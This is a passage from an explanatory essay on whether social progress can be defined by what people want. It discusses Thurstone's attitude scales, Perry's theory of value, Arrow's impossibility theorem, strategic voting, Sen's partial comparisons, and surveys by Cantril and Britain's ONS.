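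Thurstone made a related point about a shop with room for only a few necktie patterns. Stocking the most popular patterns may give some customers several ties they like and others none. He advised the shop to take the most popular pattern, set aside the customers it pleases, find the favourite among the rest, and continue until another pattern would please hardly anyone new. His advice assumes the shopkeeper wants to please as many customers as possible. One who wanted instead to delight a few rich customers could use the same survey to choose different ties.

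Thurstone's basic scale also has an arbitrary zero, which limits its use for measuring progress. The scale shows which of two things people prefer, but not whether they want either. Someone may prefer a flood to an earthquake and still want neither. In 1952 Thurstone was running an experiment to find a true zero, in which he asked several hundred people to compare single birthday presents, and also to choose between getting two presents, A and B, and getting a third, C.

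Let a, b and c be the presents' positions on the ordinary scale, and let k be the unknown amount we must add to each to measure it from true zero. If people are evenly divided between the first two presents together and the third alone, then (a + k) + (b + k) = c + k, so k = c − a − b. With positions of 1, 2 and 5, for example, k is 2, and the presents are worth 3, 4 and 7. This works only if the value of two presents is the sum of their separate values. Thurstone thought this reasonable for a handful of objects, but it would fail for a coffee grinder and a bag of coffee beans, which are worth more together.

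### Offences, nationalities and a film about gambling

Thurstone and his co-workers used paired comparisons to study moral judgments. They gave high-school pupils pairs of offences and asked which was more serious. The pupils did this a day or two before seeing a film about the life of a gambler, a few days afterwards, and again about six months later. After the film they considered gambling much more serious than before. Thurstone wrote that in many experiments of this type only half the effect of a film had worn off after six months.

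These pupils lived in small towns in Illinois, where children saw few films. In a similar experiment in Chicago, the researchers gave pupils at Hyde Park High School free tickets to a nearby cinema and found only a very slight effect. Thurstone concluded that one film more or less makes little difference to children in a large city. His explanation is plausible, but town and city pupils may have differed in other ways, and his 1952 summary gives no figures for either effect.

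These results reveal a problem with building a standard of progress from such judgments. Suppose a county measures its progress by how far it reduces the offences that its residents consider most serious. After residents see the film, a raid on a gambling den counts for more than it did a week earlier, though gambling does no more harm. The county could also improve its score without preventing any offences, by showing films that make its most common ones look trivial. Thurstone's method would accurately record the change in opinion, but it could not show whether the audience had learned something true about gambling or had only been moved by a good story.

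The wording of the question can also affect the result. One of Thurstone's students, Eggan, gave five groups the same pairs of nationalities but asked each group a different question. One group said which nationality they would rather associate with, another which they would rather have as a fellow student, and another which they would rather have their sister marry. The percentages differed considerably, but the order of the nationalities was essentially the same. This is good evidence that people had a stable order of preference, but weaker evidence for the measured distances between nationalities. Thurstone thought the wording probably had a tremendous effect on the spread of felt values, and that spread supplies the unit of distance.

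The nationality studies also show why a scale of preferences cannot serve as a moral standard without further argument. Thurstone said that such studies could establish objectively which of two groups was more tolerant, but he did not infer that more tolerance was always better. A completely tolerant person, in his sense, would not prefer his own nationality to any other, and Thurstone doubted that either this or extreme prejudice was ideal. This was his own view, which the comparisons could neither support nor refute.

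### Doubts about measuring attitudes

Floyd House, a sociologist at the University of Virginia, had a more basic worry, that the answers might not reveal people's attitudes at all. In *Measurement in Sociology*, a paper he first read at a meeting of sociologists in December 1932, he agreed that social science should be as quantitative as possible. But he thought some attitudes might lie so deep in a personality that neither ticking a statement nor any simple act would reveal them. To learn those, a researcher might have to study a person's behaviour extensively and over a long time, using methods that would not yield precise numbers.

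Read Bain, another sociologist, had attacked attitude research from the opposite side in 1928. He held that feelings, wishes and attitudes meant nothing unless researchers interpreted them as overt behaviour, and he saw little evidence that people's answers to questions matched what they did. Thurstone answered that actions are no better a guide to attitudes. A shopkeeper in a dry town may praise Prohibition and never touch whiskey because his customers are watching, and still wish that the saloon would reopen. Samuel Stouffer's doctoral thesis found fairly good agreement between people's answers about Prohibition and their conduct. Thurstone found this interesting but said it did not validate the scale, since a man's words and deeds can agree and both be misleading. To learn his real attitude, his friends would have to ask him privately, when he felt free to speak.

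This is a good reply to Bain, but it concedes much of House's argument. By Thurstone's own account, an attitude scale is suitable only where people can reasonably be expected to tell the truth. House pointed out that researchers have to judge this by criteria the scale does not provide. He thought people in 1932 would readily admit to prejudice against other nationalities, since many were proud of it. He was less confident about sexual attitudes, or about how people rated themselves against others in their group. He preferred the work of Stuart Rice, who inferred attitudes from votes in real elections, where people know something is at stake. But election returns don't cover most of what a sociologist might want to know, such as whether people think gambling is worse than theft.

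Thurstone's techniques did well on less delicate subjects. In one experiment, several hundred men took less than five minutes to rate how much they liked each of forty foods, choosing among nine descriptive phrases. They also marked what they would choose from sixteen menus. Thurstone and his colleagues used the ratings alone to predict the proportion who would choose each item. Of their 56 predictions, the largest error was between 3 and 4 percentage points, except in a choice between roast beef and fried chicken, where it was 8 points. The men were choosing on paper, so the experiment showed that one set of stated preferences could predict another, on a subject few people have reason to lie about. It does little to answer House's doubts about attitudes that people conceal from others, or even from themselves. Those doubts apply to the descriptive claim itself, because researchers can't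 show that a change matches what a group wants if their survey hasn't captured what it wants.

### Lundberg's scale of values

Lundberg was one of the most vigorous supporters of quantitative sociology. In his leisure study, as Catton paraphrases it in the volume by de Grazia and colleagues, he said it would hardly be scientific to assert final criteria of human well-being and social desirability. But he thought it perfectly possible for science to determine a community's existing scale of values.

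The second half of this position rests on Lundberg's view of what values are. Catton reports in an encyclopedia article, *Lundberg, George*, that Lundberg complained that social scientists had turned the verb "valuating" into the noun "values" and then gone looking for the thing it named. For Lundberg, people value things by choosing among them or responding to them selectively, and a sociologist can infer a person's standards from this behaviour. He and Mary Steele studied social choices in a Vermont village. People tended to choose others from classes near their own, though somewhat more often above it than below, and belonging to the same church was one of the clearest influences. Catton thought such results implied a scale of values, although the villagers may never have put one into words.

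The first half of the position limits what sociologists can do with the scale. Lundberg held that scientists can state what is likely to happen under specified conditions, but can judge the outcome good or bad only by some specified standard. He added that "these standards are not themselves set by the scientific methods" that produce the findings. Like Weber's, his position therefore supports the descriptive claim, but the normative claim still needs a bridge premise.

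He did hope that measurement would be useful in practice. In 1950 he wrote that people have always had visions of the good life, and that these changing visions had to be reliably assessed before they could be put into effect. This is a claim about how to give people what they want, if someone has decided to do so. In a 1949 exchange with the sociologist Jessie Bernard, he denied that science would necessarily serve "socially desirable ends", but he was optimistic that in the long run people would use it for ends that most people desired.

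The same exchange is strong evidence that Lundberg did not define progress by popular desire. He wrote that dictators need considerable popular support to last long, and may have the support of the overwhelming majority. He also said that he would go on resisting the trend towards totalitarian government because he disliked it. If progress meant movement towards what most people want, a popular dictatorship could be progress, and Lundberg would have been resisting it. He called his preference for democracy a bias, not a scientific conclusion, which suggests that he kept measuring what the public wants separate from deciding what to support.

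Lundberg was less careful about freedom. In 1944 he wrote that people are free when they feel free, and that they feel free when they are thoroughly used to their way of life. This definition turns a disputed value into something a survey could measure, but it also implies that a serf who has never imagined leaving his lord's estate is free. A similar definition of progress would have the same defect, since it would count a society as advancing whenever its members felt that it was.

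Other sociologists of the period worked on parts of the problem. Stuart Dodd and Catton developed detailed methods for measuring values on a large scale, which could help distinguish a subculture from the culture around it. Bain argued about what should count as evidence of an attitude. Hornell Hart wrote about both social progress and scales of value judgments. A sociologist could have any of these interests without defining progress as movement up a measured scale, since one can measure a town's values to describe the town or to persuade its residents to change them. Crediting any of the four with that definition would require a passage in which he states it.

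Anyone who adopted that definition would face an objection that the sociologist Harry Alpert raised against Lundberg's definitions in general. Lundberg was willing to define a concept by how it is measured, so that intelligence, for example, is whatever intelligence tests measure. In his essay for de Grazia and colleagues, Alpert granted that such definitions are clear, but said that clarity gives no reason to choose one clear definition over another. Physicists keep their definitions of pressure and volume because these quantities are related in regular ways, as in Boyle's law. One could define progress with equal clarity as movement up Westchester's scale of values, or up Chicago's, or as growth in the number of churches.

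### Hidden premises and separate roles

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal doubted that social scientists could keep their values out of their work just by deciding to. In *An American Dilemma* (1944), his study of race relations in the United States, he argued that researchers' values guide their choice of problems and concepts, so researchers who claim to have no value premises have usually just left them unstated. If pupils are asked to rank a list of offences that includes gambling but omits paying workers too little to live on, they can't show how serious they consider underpayment. The resulting scale will look like the pupils' moral outlook, but it will partly reflect the outlook of whoever wrote the list.

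Myrdal wanted researchers to state their value premises openly. For his own study he chose what he called the American Creed, a set of ideals including liberty and equal opportunity, partly because he thought Americans believed in it. Using the Creed was close to judging a society by its own desires, but he presented it as a premise, not a result. He also found that the Creed conflicted with what many Americans wanted in particular cases. A white resident of a segregated town could sincerely support equal opportunity and also want to keep black children out of the local school. In a survey, majorities could support both. A researcher who treats the general ideal as the group's real standard has to defend that choice, because the survey answers alone don't show which should prevail.

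Lundberg responded to demands that social scientists take sides by arguing that scientist and citizen are separate roles, even when one person fills both. He made this argument in a review of a book by the sociologist Robert Lynd, who wanted social scientists to help bring about change as well as study it. Lynd had criticised the economist Wesley Mitchell for saying that his organisation would report the facts about trade unions without offering opinions about their promise or danger. Lundberg thought investigators could properly predict the effects of union growth, but saw no reason why they should also have to label those effects a promise or a danger. As citizens, they could vote and argue like anyone else, with no greater voice than other citizens were willing to give them. Thurstone made the same distinction in 1952, saying that social scientists would have low prestige as long as they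 confused science with propaganda.

This separation gives experts no special say over values, unlike Hertzler's plan for specialised minorities. But critics complained that it left the choice among values unexamined. *Social Science Objectivity and Value Neutrality*, a 1962 article, lists "a neglect of the scientific evaluation of value theory" among the harms of suppressing ethical commitments, along with the habit of equating objectivity with indifference to ethical judgments.

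The charge is fair if researchers stop once they have a scale. Lundberg's separation of roles, like Weber's, also lets them test the factual beliefs behind people's values and argue as citizens about which values are best. But it doesn't help with that argument, and if a county's residents are surveyed well but never have the argument, they will know what they want without having examined whether those wants are good.

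Alpert gave a case where the two roles are hard to keep apart. In 1950 the American Sociological Society passed a resolution deploring the loyalty oath that the University of California required of its staff. Lundberg objected that the society was a scientific body and not a pressure group. Alpert replied that a scientific society must concern itself with the conditions that make science possible. If scholars can lose their jobs over their politics, some will avoid controversial research, and the findings will suffer. Alpert was right that scientists have a professional stake in such matters, but his argument also relies on the bridge premise that science is worth protecting, which sociologists could easily have stated in their resolution.

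### Perry's theory of value as interest

Lundberg left it to others to say what makes anything valuable. The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry gave an answer that would let researchers identify values by finding out what people care about. He published his theory in 1926 and restated it in *Realms of Value* (1954). In the book's first chapter, where he sets out *The Definition of Value in Terms of Interest*, Perry says that a thing has value when it is the object of an interest, whatever that interest is.

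Perry used "interest" to cover liking, desiring, loving and hoping, along with their opposites, and not just curiosity or selfish advantage. He formally defined an interest as "a train of events determined by expectation of its outcome". Peace is an object of interest, for example, when people act because they expect their actions to bring peace about or prevent it. Interests can therefore be positive or negative, and an observer can look for them in what people do as well as in what they say.

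Moore would have asked whether something that people take an interest in is really good. Perry answered critics who said "this is not what is meant by 'value'" by denying that the word had one established meaning. People use it in many ways, he argued, so a theory has to select or create a meaning and then show that the definition fits existing usage, is clear and fruitful, and describes the facts of life it refers to. This makes Moore's test less decisive, since Perry was not claiming to report what everyone already meant. But it also weakens the connection between "valuable" and "worth pursuing". On Perry's definition, even closing the park to a religious minority has value, because the majority wants it.

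Perry therefore needed a way to compare interests. In the book's fourth chapter, Perry discusses *Gradation, Integration, and Mutation* and gives seven standards:

| Standard | What gives an interest or its object a higher rank | What it can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | The person chooses one object over another | Objects of the same interest |
| Intensity | The person feels it more keenly, as with food when hungry | Objects of the same interest |
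| Strength | It wins out over the person's other interests in competing for energy | Interests of one person |
| Duration | It lasts longer | Any interests |
| Number | There are more interests on its side | Any interests |
| Enlightenment | It depends on fewer errors and more knowledge | Any interests |
| Inclusiveness | It contains the other interest and something more | A whole and its parts |

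The standards can conflict. Three people may want a clinic desperately, while four mildly want a bandstand. Perry warned against slipping from one standard to another, using the example of a bombed city. There is more suffering when the whole population suffers than when one person does, because more people suffer, but it does not follow that any of them suffers more intensely. He also denied that better information would remove every conflict. A nation may want territory because it has false expectations of what it will gain, and its interest can then be criticised as mistaken. But the wolf, he argued, is no less intelligent than the sheep, and some people who do evil know exactly what they want.

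Perry objected to scoring each interest on each standard and multiplying the scores, because someone would first have to decide how much intensity is worth a given amount of duration or enlightenment. The weights would be arbitrary or would come from some further interest of the person choosing them. Even a perfect Thurstone scale would not solve this problem. It measures how people compare items on the question they are asked, not how much weight their answers should get relative to how long they will care or how well they understand the choice.

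Perry used inclusiveness to get around the problem. A whole set of interests exceeds any one of its parts by every standard, because it contains that part and more. If the council in the earlier example can give both groups what they want by building a hospital with a small park beside it, this serves more interests than a hospital alone would. The council can conclude this without deciding how to weigh a patient's wish against a walker's.

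But the test requires the larger plan to include the smaller interest, and calling a project the will of the whole town does not make it include the wishes of the people it overrides. When a plot has room for only a hospital or a factory, neither plan includes the other. Perry acknowledged that comparing a whole with its parts does not settle conflicts between mutually exclusive interests. He looked for social unity in people's interest in one another's interests, as when a mother wants her child's hunger satisfied. Residents who want the hospital may likewise care whether their neighbours find work, and may look for another site for the factory. If there is no other site, the council still has to choose which residents' wishes to reject.

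## Whether many people's values can be combined into one: results from 1951 on

A council that can't satisfy everyone might build whatever most residents prefer. But there may be no such project, even if every resident has a clear ranking. Suppose 900 residents fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 hospital supporters | Hospital | Park | Factory |
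| 300 park supporters | Park | Factory | Hospital |
| 300 factory supporters | Factory | Hospital | Park |

The hospital beats the park by 600 to 300, because the factory supporters also prefer it to the park. The park beats the factory by 600 to 300, with the help of the hospital supporters. But the factory beats the hospital by 600 to 300, because the park supporters like the hospital least. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each resident's preferences are consistent. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

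Majority voting does not always produce a circle. In the town's earlier ballots, the park beat both other projects. But when it does, whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner. If the council puts the hospital against the park and then the winner against the factory, the factory wins. If it starts with the park against the factory, the hospital wins.

A measure of progress has a worse problem, because it can count every change as progress even when the town ends up where it started. Suppose the town replaces its factory with a park, then the park with a hospital, then the hospital with a factory. Each time, 600 of the 900 residents prefer the new option to the one it replaces, so by majority preference each change is progress, although nobody has changed their mind.

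Majority votes are especially likely to go in circles when people are dividing something up. The economist Amartya Sen illustrates this with a cake in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (published in 1999). If three people each care only about their own slice, any two of them can vote to take the third's slice and share it. Since somebody always has a slice to lose, a majority can overturn every division. Sen contrasts this with a famine that a government has failed to prevent, where voters may be nearly unanimous. Many disputes about progress, such as those over taxes and wages, are more like dividing the cake.

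### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student, asked whether any other rule would do better. Earlier writers had studied particular voting methods. Arrow instead wrote down conditions that a good rule should meet, and looked for rules that met them all. He published the result in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, there are five conditions:

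1. The rule works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
2. It always ranks all the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never in a circle.
3. If everyone prefers the hospital to the park, the group's ranking puts the hospital above the park.
4. The group's ranking of the hospital against the park depends only on how people rank those two against each other, and not on where they put the factory. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
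5. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group's ranking follows whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that when two or more people rank three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions.

Majority voting between pairs fails only the second condition. A points system named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda never produces a circle, but it fails the fourth condition. Suppose each ballot gives two points to the first choice, one to the second and none to the third. If 450 residents rank the hospital first, the park second and the factory third, while 550 rank the park first, the hospital second and the factory third, the park wins by 1,550 points to 1,450. If the 450 then come to prefer the factory to the park, the park drops to 1,100 points and the hospital wins. The hospital and the park have swapped places even though no resident has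 changed their mind about which of the two is better.

The three groups in the voting cycle can also show why the conditions clash. Call a set of people decisive if the town's ranking must follow them whenever they all agree about a pair of projects. Suppose the hospital supporters and park supporters are together decisive. They all prefer the park to the factory, so the town must rank the park above the factory. If the town also ranks the hospital above the factory, it follows the hospital supporters against everyone else. If it doesn't, the factory is at least level with the hospital, so consistency puts the park above the hospital, which only the park supporters want. Either way, the town follows one group of 300 against the other 600.

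By the fourth condition, those 300 must prevail whenever people line up in the same way on that pair. It follows that they also prevail on other pairs. Suppose the pair is the hospital and the factory, and the 300 are the hospital's supporters. Now suppose they rank the hospital first, the factory second and the park third, while everyone else puts the factory first. The hospital must come above the factory, because the 300 prevail on that pair, and the factory must come above the park, because everybody ranks them that way. So the hospital must come above the park, however the other 600 rank those two. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, so the 300 are decisive.

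The same argument applies to the 300. If they are split into two groups of 150, one of those groups is decisive. Splitting each decisive group in turn eventually leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator. The argument can start with the whole town because the third condition makes the town decisive.

Some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, have concluded that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. That goes beyond what Arrow proved. His theorem rules out a general rule that uses only rankings and always produces a complete, consistent ranking for the group. So a researcher can't use such a rule for the proposal's second step, combining people's answers. But a particular group's preferences may still combine into a consistent ranking, people can report more than a ranking, and a researcher may not need to rank every pair of options,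 though each of these ways around the theorem has drawbacks.

### Preferences along a line

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting works when everyone's preferences fall along a common line. Suppose the council has settled on a park and asks how many acres it should cover. Each resident has a favourite size, and likes other sizes less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If the number of residents is odd, one of them is in the middle when they are ordered by favourite size. Suppose she wants four acres. Four acres beats any larger park, because the residents who want four acres or less make up more than half the town. It beats any smaller park for the same reason. Black proved that majority voting also ranks the other sizes consistently.

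The hospital, park and factory can't be placed on a line in this way. Whichever project is in the middle, nobody with single-peaked preferences would rank it last, but in the voting cycle each project is some group's last choice. Morreau (2025) likewise points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no ordering of the options makes these preferences single-peaked.

The council could get a consistent answer by asking only about acres, but residents who wanted a factory would then have no way to say so. Public discussion is a more attractive method. If residents come to see the choice as mainly a matter of cost, for example, their preferences may fit on a line even if they still disagree about how much to spend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence that deliberation sometimes helps in this way. Deliberation is less promising for dividing a cake, because people who understand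 one another perfectly may still each want the largest slice.

Even where the method works, it ignores how much people care, as the council's first ballot did.

### Adding up how much people care

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed how a group score could reflect how strongly people prefer each option, using their choices between gambles. Suppose a hospital supporter thinks getting the park for certain is just as good as a 90 per cent chance of the hospital and a 10 per cent chance of the factory. If we score the hospital at 1 and the factory at 0 for her, the park scores 0.9.

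Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences among gambles follow the standard theory of rational choice under risk, on which people rank gambles by their average score. He assumed the same of the group's preferences, and added that whenever every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. He proved that the group's score for any option x must then be a weighted sum of its members' scores, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking:

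W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Here u₁(x) is the first person's score for x, and w₁ is the weight of her score. The table applies the formula to the voting cycle, treating each group of 300 as one person.

| | Hospital | Park | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital supporters | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Park supporters | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Factory supporters | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
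| Total with factory supporters counted double | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The ranking no longer goes in a circle, but it depends on the weights. With equal weights, the park comes first and the factory last. Counting the factory supporters double swaps the two.

The gambles can't determine the weights, because they show how a woman's feelings about the park compare with her own feelings about the hospital, not with her unemployed neighbour's feelings. Scoring everyone's favourite at 1 and least favourite at 0 treats a kidney patient who needs the hospital to live as having no more at stake than a healthy man who mildly prefers it. Sen proved that numerical scores don't get around Arrow's theorem without some comparison between people.

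Arrow had excluded such comparisons because he thought they had no meaning. Many economists of the time agreed, persuaded by Lionel Robbins and others that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Sen thinks this is too sceptical, and cites the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that we can hardly understand other people's feelings without comparing them with our own. Ordinary experience supports Sen. A nurse with two patients and one dose of morphine can usually tell which of them is in more pain, though she couldn't put a number on the difference.

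A council that accepts these comparisons still has to decide whether to add up the scores. Sen objects that a sum ignores how well-being is distributed. If a man's disability reduces the enjoyment he gets from each pound, a government that maximises total enjoyment will give him less money than his neighbours, although he is already worse off. One alternative is to choose whatever is best for the worst-off person. This requires judging only who is worse off, not how much worse, and Sen reports that even this weaker comparison is enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

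Residents could also grade each project as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible. The council would then rank the projects by their median grade, the middle one when a project's grades are put in order. With an odd number of residents, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades instead of rankings. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that grading opened up possibilities his theorem had left out. But the grades must mean roughly the same thing to everyone, and Thurstone had turned to paired comparisons because such words often mean different things to different people. If people's thresholds for awarding grades may differ widely, a theorem much like Arrow's applies.

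### Sen's partial comparisons

In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) developed a position between comparing everyone's welfare exactly and not comparing it at all. In his Nobel lecture, he illustrates it with Nero burning Rome. Most people would agree that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost. They can be sure of this even if they can't put Nero's pleasure and a baker's grief on one exact scale.

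Suppose the town's residents can't agree on an exact weight for the factory supporters, but all accept that it is between half and one and a half times the weight of the other groups. The park has the highest total at every weight in that range and the hospital the second highest, so the council can rank all three options without an exact weight. But if some residents think the weight could be as high as twice that of the other groups, the council can no longer rank any two of the options.

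Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that richer information of this kind is the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem. But the comparisons require evidence. Sen suggests looking beyond people's feelings to their incomes, health or capabilities. He prefers capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. There are good reasons for looking beyond feelings, but it changes the proposal. A council that gives the factory supporters extra weight because they are poor is relying on a view about which facts make one person's want more urgent than another's, as well as on what residents want.

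### The value judgment inside the rule

Arrow called his conditions "value judgments", and each of them can be challenged on moral grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Paul wants some of Peter's money and Peter wants to keep it. In one case Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and in the other Paul is rich and Peter is poor. A rule that considers only which outcome each man prefers must treat the two transfers alike, though most people think it matters whether the money goes to the poor man or the rich one. A researcher who leaves wealth out of her calculations therefore assumes that this difference doesn't matter.

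Even requiring a group to follow a unanimous preference can conflict with other values. Sen showed that no rule can handle every set of preferences, respect unanimity and also give each of at least two people the final say over some private matter. His original example involved a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides about his own reading, the neighbour reads the book and the prude doesn't. Yet both would prefer the prude to read it instead, so letting each man decide for himself overrides a preference they share.

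The council could ask residents which rule to use, or how much the factory supporters should count, instead of judging these matters itself. But it would then need a rule for combining their 900 opinions. Sen notes that if comparisons between people are only opinions, combining those opinions looks like another problem of social choice. If some people are objectively more miserable than others, evidence can narrow the range of reasonable weights. But two economists who agree exactly about who is miserable can still disagree about whether to maximise the total or help the worst-off first.

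The descriptive claim can still be made if it names the rule. Anyone with the scores can check the claim that "the park moved the town towards what its residents wanted, adding their scores with equal weights". But the bridge premise must now say that people should get what they want as combined by that particular rule. A factory supporter could accept that people's wishes matter but reject equal weights because his family needs the wages, and nothing in the scores would show that he is mistaken.

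### When answers set the standard

All of these rules depend on honest answers. In the earlier points system example, 450 residents prefer the hospital, then the park, then the factory. They have a reason to lie, because the park wins if they report their real rankings, but the hospital wins if they rank the park last.

The other 550 residents may expect this and pretend to like the hospital least. If they do, the park wins with 1,100 points, the factory gets 1,000 and the hospital 900. The published ranking then puts the factory above the hospital, although all 1,000 residents prefer the hospital to the factory. Borda reportedly answered this kind of objection by saying that his scheme was meant for honest people. Nicholas of Cusa, who recommended a similar method for electing Holy Roman Emperors in the fifteenth century, wanted the voters to swear an oath first.

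Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that the problem is general. If a rule uses people's rankings to pick one winner without using chance, and at least three options can win, then somebody can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking, unless one person is a dictator.

Asking for more detailed answers doesn't remove the temptation to misreport preferences. In the table of scores, the hospital supporters can report 0 for the park instead of 0.9. With equal weights, this cuts the park's total from 1.9 to 1.0, and the hospital wins with 1.5. The same incentive can arise when AI developers train a system on many people's ratings.

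Single-peaked preferences offer some protection against people misreporting what they want. Suppose the council builds a park of the size the middle resident wants, four acres. A resident who wants six gains nothing by claiming to want twenty, because she is already above the middle. If she claims to want two, she can only pull the result further from six. But this protection depends on everyone's preferences fitting on the line.

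The theorem shows that people can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying, but it doesn't show that this happens often. A resident filling in an anonymous survey with thousands of others rarely knows how they will answer, and her own form will almost never change the result. Organised groups are a more serious worry, because a trade union or a church can tell its members to put the rival project last. Thurstone relied on people to speak freely in private, but if their answers determine where the money goes, they have a reason to lie even in private. This adds to House's doubts about whether surveys capture what people want.

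### Progress without a complete ranking

Arrow's second condition requires a ranking of every option, but calling a change progress requires comparing only the society before it with the society after it. Kitcher holds that ethical progress means improving an existing state rather than approaching a fixed endpoint. In *Deus Ex Machina*, O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues endorse this part of his 2011 account of ethics but dispute the theory he builds around it about the nature of ethics. Kitcher returned to the subject in "Social Progress" (*Social Philosophy and Policy*, 2017).

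This is a good reply to the claim that Arrow's theorem makes progress impossible, and it fits Wallis's view that people can sometimes tell which of two things is more desirable without knowing what is most desirable. But a method that compares only two states at a time can still lead in a circle, as it did in the town that went from factory to park to hospital and back.

One method that can't produce circular rankings is to call a change an improvement only if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, after Vilfredo Pareto. It became the main criterion of the new welfare economics in the 1940s because it doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's. It resembles Hertzler's requirement that a test of progress not represent lower worth from any point of view. Neither can determine whether a change is progress when one class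 gains and another loses, which is the case Ross worried about. Abolishing slavery, for example, was not a Pareto improvement, because slaveholders lost by it.

Gibbard found that a related way of relaxing Arrow's demands also gives objectors great power. Suppose ties in the group's ranking don't have to carry over, so the hospital can tie with the park and the park with the factory, even though the hospital beats the factory. If Arrow's other conditions still hold, some set of people must get their way whenever they all agree, and each of them can stop the group from preferring anything he opposes. If the set includes everybody, one slaveholder can stop the group from ever ranking abolition above slavery.

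Sen's partial comparisons avoid such circles. If option A beats B at every weight in the accepted range, and B beats C at every weight in that range, then A also beats C at every one of those weights. Abolition can count as an improvement as long as no weight in the range makes the slaveholders' losses exceed the gains of the people they had enslaved. Someone still has to defend the range, but that is easy when only an absurd weighting would change the result.

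Combining values gets harder when a change has to be judged by several criteria at once, like the factory that provides jobs but pollutes the air. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Arrow's theorem can apply to criteria in place of people. If a town has three criteria and always prefers whichever option does better on two of them, its preferences can form a cycle, just as the residents' did. The philosopher Susan Hurley replied that the theorem doesn't apply, at least for moral values. She argued that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so there is no reason to require a rule that works for every possible ranking. Even if Hurley is right that the theorem doesn't stop the town from combining its moral criteria, the town still has to weigh the jobs against the clean air.

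In *Social Progress... A Compass*, a chapter for the International Panel on Social Progress, Richardson, Schokkaert and colleagues accept that there are many values and principles by which to judge progress. In the final draft (IPSP, 2017), they leave the trade-offs between these to "an intelligent conversation".

Without such a conversation, how much the council can claim depends on where the town starts. If all 900 residents prefer any of the three projects to an empty plot, building the park there is an improvement by everyone's own ranking, and the voting cycle doesn't matter. If the town later demolishes the park to build the hospital, 600 residents will get something they prefer and 300 will lose their first choice. To call that progress, the council has to say why the gain to the 600 outweighs the loss to the 300.

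## Surveys of what people want as measures of progress, 1960s to now

Any rule for combining people's wishes needs a record of those wishes. Around 1960, the American psychologist Hadley Cantril set out to collect one across much of the world. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* gives his sample as 18,653 adults in 14 countries, all interviewed face to face by native interviewers. The interviewers asked an open question about people's wishes and hopes for the future, and another about their worries and fears.

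People could answer in their own words, so Cantril's team didn't have to decide in advance what anyone might want, unlike the council, which offered a hospital, a park and a factory. But the team did have to sort the answers afterwards. One category, for values and character, included people who wanted emotional stability, acceptance by others, an answer to their religious problems or a disciplined life. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Cantril (1965)* lists becoming anti-social and having no sense of personal worth in the matching category of fears. Someone who wanted more discipline and someone who wanted to be accepted were therefore counted as hoping for the same kind of thing. In most of the countries, people spoke most often about their standard of living, and then about family and health.

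Cantril also wanted a numerical measure, and used a scale he had developed with F. P. Kilpatrick. Each person first describes the best and worst lives they can imagine for themselves, then says where they stand on a ladder from the worst life to the best. A farmer's best life might include a well and a son at school, while a dentist's might include a house by the sea. If both place themselves on rung six, they are equally far along by their own standards, even though the dentist is much richer.

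For a single person, a move up this ladder comes very close to what the proposal means by progress. But a person's idea of the best life can also change. Suppose the farmer's daughter goes to the city, eats better than she ever has, and sees how other people live. She may drop from rung six to rung four because she now wants more, even though she has more of what she used to want. Someone else may climb two rungs by giving up hope of anything better. An average ladder score mixes these changes with real gains and losses. Researchers can separate them only if they record what each person puts at the top every time they ask, which Cantril's open questions made possible but a ladder question alone does not.

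### Britain asks what matters

In November 2010 the British prime minister, David Cameron, invited the Office for National Statistics (ONS) to develop measures of national well-being and progress. Jil Matheson, who headed the country's statistical service, thought this required understanding what matters most to people, so her staff spent nearly five months asking them. ONS's *Measuring what matters* (2011) reports 34,000 contributions, including about 7,900 completed questionnaires, and 175 events with about 7,250 participants, from schoolchildren to hospital patients.

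Respondents to the questionnaire chose from a list the things in life that mattered to them. The five most common choices were health; close ties to friends and family; a good relationship with a spouse or partner; satisfying work and economic security; and the state of the environment. When respondents were asked which of these things a measure of national well-being should reflect, four of the top five were the same, but education and training replaced the relationship with a spouse or partner. People may value a happy marriage more than education and still not want the government to measure marriages. A definition of social progress based on what people want therefore has to specify whether it means what they want in their own lives or what they want a government to pursue.

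People who wrote in their own words brought up things that ONS had not expected. They mentioned religion, particularly Christianity, considerably more often than staff had anticipated. Staff had expected comments on the environment, but most were about good local green spaces, not wider environmental problems. Children at school events listed breakfast, computer games and Christmas. Some young adults listed make-up, alcohol and fast food.

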